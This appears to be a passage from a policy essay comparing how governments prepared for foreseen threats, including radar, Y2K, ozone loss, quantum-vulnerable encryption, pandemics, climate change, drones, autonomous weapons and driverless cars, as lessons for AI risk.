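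Most of the cases Sinick looked at were poor comparisons for AI. He set climate change aside because he expected it to do far less damage than AI, and to hurt poor people in poor countries more than policymakers. Solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a risk. Even the highest estimate he found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years before governments set out to eradicate it, so he could learn little from it about new dangers.

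The financial crisis was the most useful case. It hurt businesses, workers and many people in power, yet they failed to foresee it and coordinate to prevent it. Sinick blamed overconfidence, neglect of unlikely disasters, and the lack of any agency responsible for some of the risks. He called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the idea that policymakers will deal with AI successfully. He also thought the Cuban missile crisis was evidence against this idea. Leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war, and he argued that taking even a 1% risk of one was bad enough.

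MIRI acknowledged that the work was shallow. Sinick based his account of the financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and his account of the ozone layer on the first 100 pages of another. MIRI published the findings early to get suggestions, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The six features suit MIRI's question, which was about AGI alone, but they suit the wider range of AI threats less well. Climate change failed the test partly because leaders expect other people to suffer most, but they may expect the same of AI that takes jobs from young workers. The features also leave out how visible a threat was and who could see it. Those questions matter more here, and the six cases below can be compared on them.

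### Three cases usually counted as successes

In the 1930s the British public knew about the danger from bombers. German air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, and in November 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, searched its files for ideas about air defence and found very few. He warned that Britain would probably lose any war that started within ten years unless scientists found a new way to defend against air attack.

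The ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935 without knowing what it was looking for. Officials had wondered about a death ray and asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether radio waves could disable a pilot. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that they could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough of them for a receiver to detect it. In late February, the two men detected a bomber flying near a BBC transmitter. By September 1939, around 20 radar stations covered the coast, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) had spent years practising how to turn a radar reading into orders for a fighter pilot. The system helped the RAF hold off German daylight attacks in the summer of 1940.

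The forecasts behind this effort were far too high, though they still led to a useful defence. British planners in the late 1930s feared that bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war, but it killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. Radar did little at first against night raids, because fighter pilots could not find bombers in the dark even when controllers sent them to the right area.

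The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. The American programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but hardly anyone acted. Most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s, and President Bill Clinton did not appoint someone to coordinate the federal effort until February 1998. Later that year Congress gave companies some legal protection if they shared information about the problem. Estimates of global repair costs commonly range from $300 billion to $600 billion.

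Few computers failed on 1 January 2000. One in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results. Programmers had left the repairs until the last few years of a very long lead time, but that seems to have been enough because they already knew how to make them.

The warning about the *ozone layer* came from theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see this happening, and manufacturers disputed the theory, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. The effort then stalled, and around 1980 DuPont, the largest producer,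 cut back its search for substitutes.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted. In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused this loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. After scientists proved the link, governments tightened the treaty to ban CFCs almost completely, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

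MIRI thought this might be a case of "surprising swiftness" but noted that people dispute whether governments acted promptly enough. The treaty came thirteen years after the theory, which was fast for a worldwide agreement, but that pace worked only because the damage built up slowly. The treaty's design may be a better model for AI than its pace. Governments started with a limit they could agree on and met regularly to revise it as the evidence improved.

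### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

Governments are preparing for a threat that a mathematician identified in 1994. Much of the encryption that protects banking, email and state secrets depends on calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in any useful time, such as working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a known result. The mathematician, Peter Shor, showed that a large enough *quantum computer*, a machine that exploits quantum physics, could do them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large. Some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years, according to *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks the work of federal agencies for Congress.

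Specialists have been able to see progress towards such a machine, which has come from mathematics as well as better hardware. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) describes how researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large the machine would have to be. In 2019 they thought it would need 20 million qubits, the quantum equivalent of a computer's bits. By 2025 the estimate had fallen below a million, and in 2026 one design using a different type of qubit needed about 23,000. Mathematicians made most of this reduction on paper, so someone tracking only the hardware would have missed it.

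Spies can also copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have the machine. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the consequence in a simple inequality. Let *s* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *m* the number of years it will take to change the encryption, and *q* the number of years until someone has a suitable quantum computer. There is already a problem if

*s* + *m* > *q*.

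Suppose an agency needs four years to change its systems and holds records that must stay secret for 15 years. Those records are safe only if the machine is at least 19 years away, which is near the far end of the range GAO cites. Like Barnett's argument about AI training, the inequality implies that the deadline for acting comes well before anyone sees harm.

MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reports that Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity consultant, told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers often pay for security after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose", he warned. He cited the Y2K repairs as the example to follow.

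The remedy is *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption based on problems expected to be hard even for quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, issued the first three standards in August 2024. President Trump's order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gives civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures, which show who wrote a message or a piece of software. The earlier target, set in 2022, was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026), and it still applies to less important systems.

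Other countries have set similar dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Britain's NCSC wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NCSC has also urged those with the most sensitive systems to complete their highest-priority work by January 2031. Australia aims to finish by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

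Agencies have done much less than these dates suggest. GAO examined 24 of the largest federal agencies and found that none had completed three basic steps: listing the systems with vulnerable encryption, estimating the cost of replacing it, and testing its replacement. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that only one agency had a complete list of its priority systems. Eighteen said they lacked the expertise to make one and had no plan to acquire it. None had tested post-quantum cryptography on its own systems. Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early for automated tools to find the vulnerable encryption, or that they were waiting for CISA to recommend some.

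These findings date from September 2025, before the president's order. According to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*, the order required each agency to name someone to lead the work within 30 days, and agencies had to submit plans by 22 October 2026. The agencies may have caught up somewhat. But the order depends on money from Congress, and the government's $7.1 billion cost estimate is based on agency figures that the agencies admit are not fully accurate.

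The timetable is also unusually short. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's finding that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption. At that pace, the standards published in August 2024 would be fully adopted between 2034 and 2044, but the first American deadline comes little more than six years after their publication.

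Some companies are well ahead. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, says that 73% of browser connections to its network already use post-quantum encryption. In December 2026 it brought its deadline for the full change forward from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). Even the leading companies have done only part of the work, because those connections still use the old mathematics to prove who is at the other end.

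Quantum-resistant encryption may be weaker than governments hoped. The attack that Anthropic's models found applies to the mathematics behind two of the three standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer and beats known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Cryptographers who reviewed it advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI might force an overhaul of encryption before quantum computers do. If he is right, much of the work governments did to prepare for quantum computers, a danger they watched for three decades, will help against a threat that arrived sooner. The most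 valuable part of that work may be knowing where each system uses encryption and being able to replace it quickly.

### Two failures

Health officials had plenty of warning that a pandemic was likely. The respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and a flu pandemic followed in 2009. Governments wrote plans, stockpiled supplies and rehearsed. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called *Crimson Contagion*, which simulated a new flu virus spreading from China to Chicago and then across the country, killing 586,000 Americans. Nineteen federal agencies and 12 states took part. A draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge, too little money, and shortages of protective equipment, which American factories could not produce enough of.

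The first Covid cases appeared two months later, too soon to fix these problems, but some of them were old. The national stockpile had given out about 85 million respirator masks in the 2009 pandemic, and officials had never replaced most of them. Britain had run a similar exercise in 2016 and learned that it could not cope with a severe pandemic. Such exercises can show officials what will go wrong, but they don't provide the money to fix it. The public inquiry into Britain's response concluded in 2024 that the government had also prepared for the wrong disease, because its plans were built around flu.

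The *Global Health Security Index*, which American and British researchers published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. Within two years, the United States and Britain had both suffered far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand. A research team called the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in 2022 and found that preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. People's trust in their government and in one another predicted infections better.

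The index may have been better than that suggests. Rich countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of Covid, and to count deaths more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both in 2023 and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Even so, a country's rank in 2019 was a poor guide to how it would do in the pandemic. The index mostly measured laws, laboratories and plans, and did not reliably show whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. Rankings of governments' readiness for AI will have the same problem.

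Some preparation did help. South Korea changed its laws after MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, and the changes let it approve Covid tests within weeks. Earlier research on coronaviruses also helped scientists produce vaccines in under a year. Hopeful writers expect defenders to learn from small harms, as South Korea did from MERS, although few other countries learned from the same outbreak.

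Governments have known about climate change for longer than about most of the other threats here. MIRI recounts that in the early 1970s scientists were still unsure whether carbon emissions would warm the planet more than smog would cool it. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun, and newspapers around the world reported it. Governments agreed on climate treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

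Governments' response to climate change is a partial failure. They acted, but so slowly that emissions kept rising for decades after the science was clear. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped make solar power cheap, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from a projected 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris agreement ten years earlier. Muehlhauser counted the money spent on climate change as evidence that leaders respond to warnings.

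### What separated the successes from the failures

| Threat | Who could see it, and when | Notice | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | The whole public, by 1932 | About 8 years | Built radar and fighters from 1935 | Held off daylight raids in 1940, but not night raids |
| Y2K | Programmers in the 1970s, managers and ministers in the 1990s | About 25 years | Repaired computers, mostly after 1995 | Few failures, though people dispute how many repairs were necessary |
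| Ozone loss | Chemists in 1974, the public soon after | 11 years before the hole was reported | Banned sprays from 1978 and signed a treaty in 1987 | CFCs almost gone, ozone recovering |
| Quantum computers | Cryptographers, since 1994 | 32 years so far | Issued standards in 2024 and set deadlines from 2030 | Unknown, and most US agencies have barely started |
| Pandemic | Health officials, by 2003 | About 17 years | Wrote plans, stockpiled and rehearsed | Millions of deaths, but fast vaccines |
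| Climate change | Scientists by 1979, the public by 1988 | Decades, with no single date of arrival | Signed treaties and subsidised clean energy | Emissions still high, projected warming somewhat lower |

More notice did not lead to better preparation. Britain had the least time to prepare and did well. Climate scientists gave governments decades of notice, and programmers also had decades but wasted most of them.

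Y2K is the only case with a fixed date. Nobody could postpone the year 2000 or argue that it might not come, so every manager could count backwards to the day when work had to start. With its order on encryption, the American government tries to create the same pressure by choosing a date itself. This is better than no date, but an agency about to miss it can ask for more time. AI has no natural deadline, and the nearest substitute is an if-then rule.

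A *known remedy* also helped. Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K date problem. The remedy for CFCs came partly from the decision to act. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. British scientists didn't know how to detect distant bombers when they began, but they found a way within weeks. Governments can therefore start without a solution, though in all three successes someone found one in time. AI threats differ in whether a remedy is known. Defenders know how to fix most software flaws, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI much more capable than people will stay under their control, and funding research might not produce a method.

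The ozone negotiators had to deal with only a small number of companies, which made nearly all CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter. Climate negotiators had to deal with almost every farm, factory and driver in the world. Frontier AI is more like CFCs in this respect, because only a handful of companies can build the best models. But AI developers would have more to lose from a ban. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to sell the replacements, while an AI developer that had to stop building frontier models would lose its main business.

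Fear of a rival made Britain spend on defence in the 1930s, and worry about foreign spies is behind the hurry over encryption. Rivalry had the opposite effect on climate policy. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set no limits for developing countries such as China. Whether a rival helps depends on whether the remedy strengthens a country or holds it back. A government can secure its own networks without worrying about falling behind China, but it may worry a good deal about that if it slows its own AI companies, just as states have been reluctant to give up armed drones.

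The cost of acting explains less than one might expect about how well people prepare for a threat. Y2K repairs were very expensive, while experts put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at only a dollar or two per person a year. Who benefits, and when, seems to matter more. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself from a problem that was due soon. A minister who pays for masks may leave office before the pandemic comes, and when a country cuts emissions, the benefit is shared with countries that don't cut theirs.

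Six cases cannot show which of these conditions matter most. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them, so almost any explanation of the outcomes will fit. A safer use of the list is to judge how closely a particular AI threat resembles the successes. Hacking resembles them fairly closely, since organisations know what to repair, fear the attackers and benefit directly from their own repairs. Loss of control hardly resembles them, except that few companies are involved.

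### Famous cases are not a random sample

People tend to choose historical cases they have heard of, and they have heard of them because something dramatic happened. Suppose that governments had good warning of 100 threats and prepared well for 60 of them. If people remember one in ten of the successes, where nothing much happened, and eight in ten of the failures, they will remember 6 successes and 32 failures. Governments would then appear to have succeeded 16% of the time instead of 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a bias that favours the sceptics.

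Other biases have the opposite effect. Someone who wants to encourage politicians will cite the ozone treaty, which has become the standard example of a treaty that worked. Britain's radar is famous partly because Britain survived. Leicht points out that France prepared too, but his readers know the Maginot Line as a joke.

A list of threats that governments could see coming leaves out warnings that proved false, which are easily forgotten. In 1976 a new swine flu killed an American soldier, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford's government vaccinated more than 40 million people in only about ten weeks. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. Officials at the time could not distinguish this warning from one that would prove true, and officials today face the same difficulty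 with AI.

After a disaster, journalists search the archives for people who predicted it and usually find some, but few people look for predictions of disasters that never happened. This makes governments look more foolish than they were, because officials may have received the one correct memo along with fifty wrong ones.

Sinick's method was better than picking famous cases, since he and MIRI wrote down what they were looking for and reported the cases that didn't fit. But they still chose from cases they could think of, and the further cases that MIRI listed for study, such as the Iraq war, nuclear proliferation and asteroids, were also well known. A fairer test would start from lists that officials made before they knew what would happen. Britain has published a national register of risks since 2008, and GAO has kept a list of high-risk government programmes since 1990. Researchers could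 take every entry from an old edition and check what the government did about each. This would still miss dangers that no official had noticed, but the success rate would not be based on cases chosen for being dramatic.

### Successful prevention looks like a false alarm

When a precaution works, people see the burdens it imposed but not the disaster it prevented. Many people call this the *prevention paradox*. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the term in 1981, used it slightly differently, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each participant. The newer meaning became common during Covid, when people pointed to half-empty hospitals as proof that lockdowns had been unnecessary.

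Y2K shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Suppose that, before 2000, someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause serious disruption if nobody repaired it, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent this. A quiet New Year was then almost equally likely either way. It should have moved that person's estimate only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

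So the quiet night provided almost no evidence about whether the danger had been real. Many people still concluded that the danger had been a hoax, which Schubert gives as an example of the confusion behind sleepwalk bias.

Better evidence comes from countries that prepared less for the Y2K bug. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they relied less on old computer systems, and they benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for customers elsewhere. The bug did make unrepaired machines fail, even before 2000. In 1997, a grocer in Michigan sued its supplier because its tills crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. People still dispute how many repairs could safely have waited until something broke.

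The ozone case is much easier to judge because scientists understand the chemistry and can measure the gases. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which countries had kept producing more CFCs every year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. People can dispute the simulation, but it lets them judge the threat without relying on how likely the disaster felt at the time.

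Most AI threats have no equivalent simulation. If governments delay a dangerous model and nothing happens, the developer will say that the model was always safe, and it may be right. Officials can make this argument easier to settle by recording, before they act, what they expect to happen without the measure and what would show that they were wrong. They can also count the faults they find. When a government repairs 1,000 vulnerabilities, as Britain did in its pilot schemes, investigators can check how many an attacker could have used, even if no attack comes.

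## Robots, driverless cars and armed drones

Robots are easier for the public to see than the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. If visible progress helps governments prepare, it should help most with machines that move about in public. But the most popular robot demonstrations are poor evidence of what robots can do.

### What a robot video is worth

In October 2024, several of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks at a launch event. "Optimus is not a canned video," Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the event. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says it is pretty clear that people were controlling the robots remotely. The hardware was capable of a bartender's job, but Tesla's software could not do the job without people, so guests who judged AI by the event would have badly overestimated it.

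Humanoid robots are often controlled remotely, and viewers often can't tell. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that most humanoids people see are either under remote control or limited to specific routes and chores. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting by itself, and five had no information either way.

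Even an honest video can mislead officials about a robot's reliability, because the maker chooses which attempt to publish. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson listed 15 tasks that he thought would challenge the best robots, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within four months the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. According to Understanding AI, its robot succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. If attempts are independent, filming three gives an 89% chance of recording at least one success, but the robot would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 700 tries.

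People also misjudge which feats are hard for robots. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that people who see a humanoid dance or run subconsciously assume it can also climb and throw. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that even picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. Gripping is harder than running because an object, unlike a floor, may shift or change shape when the robot touches it. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, a robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and its maker, Galbot, had to retrain it for every new product. Galbot says newer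 versions are twice as fast.

A labour minister who watched the race in Beijing might therefore expect robots to replace warehouse workers sooner than they will. Dismissing robot videos altogether would also be a mistake. Holson called it "wild" that a company did most of his tasks so quickly, though by September 2026 nobody seemed to have solved any of the harder tasks he published in January.

There is nothing to film when a model finds a flaw in a hospital's computer system, but in 2026 governments had much more reason to worry about that than about dancing robots. Officials who judge AI by what they can watch will probably overrate robots and underrate software.

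### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

American officials wrote rules for autonomous weapons before they had many such weapons. By 2012 the United States had been firing missiles from drones for about a decade, but people flew the drones and chose the targets. That November the Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

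Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changing its software. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, provided they do not target people. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive every requirement of the review except the legal one.

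Officials already had some experience of what could go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automatic American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The directive applied the lesson from these few defensive systems to a class of weapons that hardly existed, which is the kind of foresight that writers hopeful about government preparation expect. But it required little sacrifice, because it banned no weapon and left the final decision with the department that wanted the weapons.

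The department revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it grew from 15 to 24 pages and gained a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and the department does not seem to have announced a new version.

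An if-then rule works only if people agree on what it covers. Just Security wrote in July that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that picks targets and sends drones to attack them, since the decision to kill is increasingly made there. It is also unclear whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon yet. The CSIS report says that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy from end to end, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If specialists can't agree on whether a threshold has been passed, a rule tied to it may never take effect.

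International rules have developed much more slowly. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The forum was a reasonable choice, since the convention's members had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them widely. But members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

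In November 2026, after twelve years of talks, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week of the November talks. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), also describes a softened agreement and says activists blamed Russia and the United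 States. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the outcome a "significant achievement" and reports that she said a binding treaty was still possible.

Diplomats started talking years before drones dominated any battlefield, so lack of foresight can't explain this result. Blinding lasers were easy to ban because few armies wanted them, but several powerful armies want autonomous weapons. Countries that favour a treaty could still write one outside these talks, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

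### Defence against cheap drones

A drone can kill as effectively with a human pilot as without one, whereas a robot bartender is less impressive if a hidden operator controls it. The 2012 directive dealt with mistakes by America's own future weapons. It did nothing to protect American soldiers from other people's drones, which turned out not to need much autonomy.

Armies had several chances to notice the threat from armed drones. By late 2016 the Islamic State group was dropping small bombs on Iraqi troops from drones that anyone could buy. In 2020 Azerbaijan used larger drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences. The US Army, however, had given up most of its short-range air defences after the Cold War because it expected American aircraft to control the sky.

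Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the danger of armed drones obvious. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, gives an estimate that they cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Most of this harm has not required autonomous weapons. People still do most of the work of operating the drones, and according to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone.

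Four and a half years into that war, American units still could not easily get permission to use counter-drone equipment, including some the Pentagon had already bought. On 28 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approvals. It identified four sources of delay: permission to connect a system to military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. The Pentagon wanted to cut the wait for network permission from months to days or weeks for systems that had already passed their tests, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that buying or delivering a system will no longer count as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely.

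Two days later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is still a proposal, with a target date of October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

In 2016 Toby Harris, a member of the House of Lords, warned in a report on terrorism that drones could disrupt flights and said the British government should look into technology to stop them. In 2018 the government banned drones within one kilometre of an airport, though experts wanted five, according to a news report copied to the forum GTPlanet. That December, Gatwick airport, south of London, closed over reports of drones near the runway, with 67 reported sightings in all. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), the closure affected about 140,000 passengers and cost the airport and airlines an estimated £20 million, and the response exposed a lack of preparation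 among police, military and government officials.

Within three months of the drone sightings at Gatwick, the government widened the no-drone zone around airports to about five kilometres, and Gatwick spent millions of pounds on equipment. Police never identified a culprit, and some people doubt that there was a drone. A wider zone only keeps out people who follow the rules. Stopping a drone near a runway is hard, because jamming its signal may interfere with aircraft and shooting it down may hurt someone on the ground. In September 2025, almost seven years after Gatwick, unidentified drones closed Copenhagen's airport for about four hours.

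Much the same happened with power plants. In the autumn of 2014, unknown people flew drones over more than a dozen French nuclear plants. Thick concrete protects a reactor from a small drone, and in 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to require American plants to defend against them. The transformers that connect power stations to the grid are more exposed. After Russia began a campaign of missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's grid in October 2022, Ukrainian engineers built sandbag and concrete barriers around many transformers.

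A government can write rules early and still have poor defences, because defences take far more money and work. A few officials can write a directive about weapons that do not exist yet without anyone having to give anything up. To defend against drones, thousands of bases, airports and power stations must buy equipment for an attack that may never come, and then get permission to use it. A ranking that counted laws and policies, as the health security index of 2019 largely did, would have put the United States near the top for drones. American officials prepared for the autonomous weapons they saw coming, but like those in most other countries, they waited for attacks before responding to cheap drones and were slow even afterwards.

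### Driverless cars

Public signs of progress began in March 2004, when DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, which became Waymo, the company that now leads the American market.

State governments acted years before anyone could hire a driverless car. Nevada passed the first law on the cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012. From 2014 California required companies testing on public roads to have a permit, a trained person behind the wheel and $5 million of insurance, and to report every crash. Google had lobbied for the Nevada law, so these rules served partly to let the cars onto the roads. They also prepared California to deal with problems, because its Department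 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could revoke permits and had crash reports to use as evidence.

Arizona welcomed Uber's test cars with very few rules. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The state suspended Uber's tests only after her death.

California's permits did not prevent a serious accident either. By the summer of 2023 San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of times when driverless cars got in the way of its crews. In August the state's Public Utilities Commission nevertheless allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell rides there at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

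The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the company had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, a claim Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Although the crash happened on a public street, officials had depended on the company's own video to learn the most important fact about it.

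There was more warning of Waymo's problems on freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said construction and police activity could be different there. The week before, state senator Dave Cortese, who did not yet know about the freeway rides, had accused Waymo of "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so quickly with so little local control. That month the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

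Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. The company paused freeway rides, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars to update their software, and resumed in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and officers had to block it with their vehicles. A video of this drew more than 3.3 million views. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states as well.

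California's freeway ban seems to conflict with Waymo's safety record. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

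Both the figures and the DMV's concern can be right, because an average can hide a rare situation in which the cars do badly. Let *f* be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in such situations. Let *a* be Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers everywhere else, and *b* its relative rate in those situations. Its overall relative rate is then

*R* = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*.

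If *f* is one in a thousand and *a* is 0.13, the cars could be 50 times as dangerous as human drivers in those situations (*b* = 50) and *R* would still be about 0.18, which is Waymo's 82% reduction. Nobody has shown that the cars are nearly that dangerous in construction zones, where Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the average doesn't rule it out, and most of the miles behind it were probably on city streets. Inferring from the average that the cars are safe in construction zones would be similar to the mistake people make in Bostrom's story of ever safer robots.

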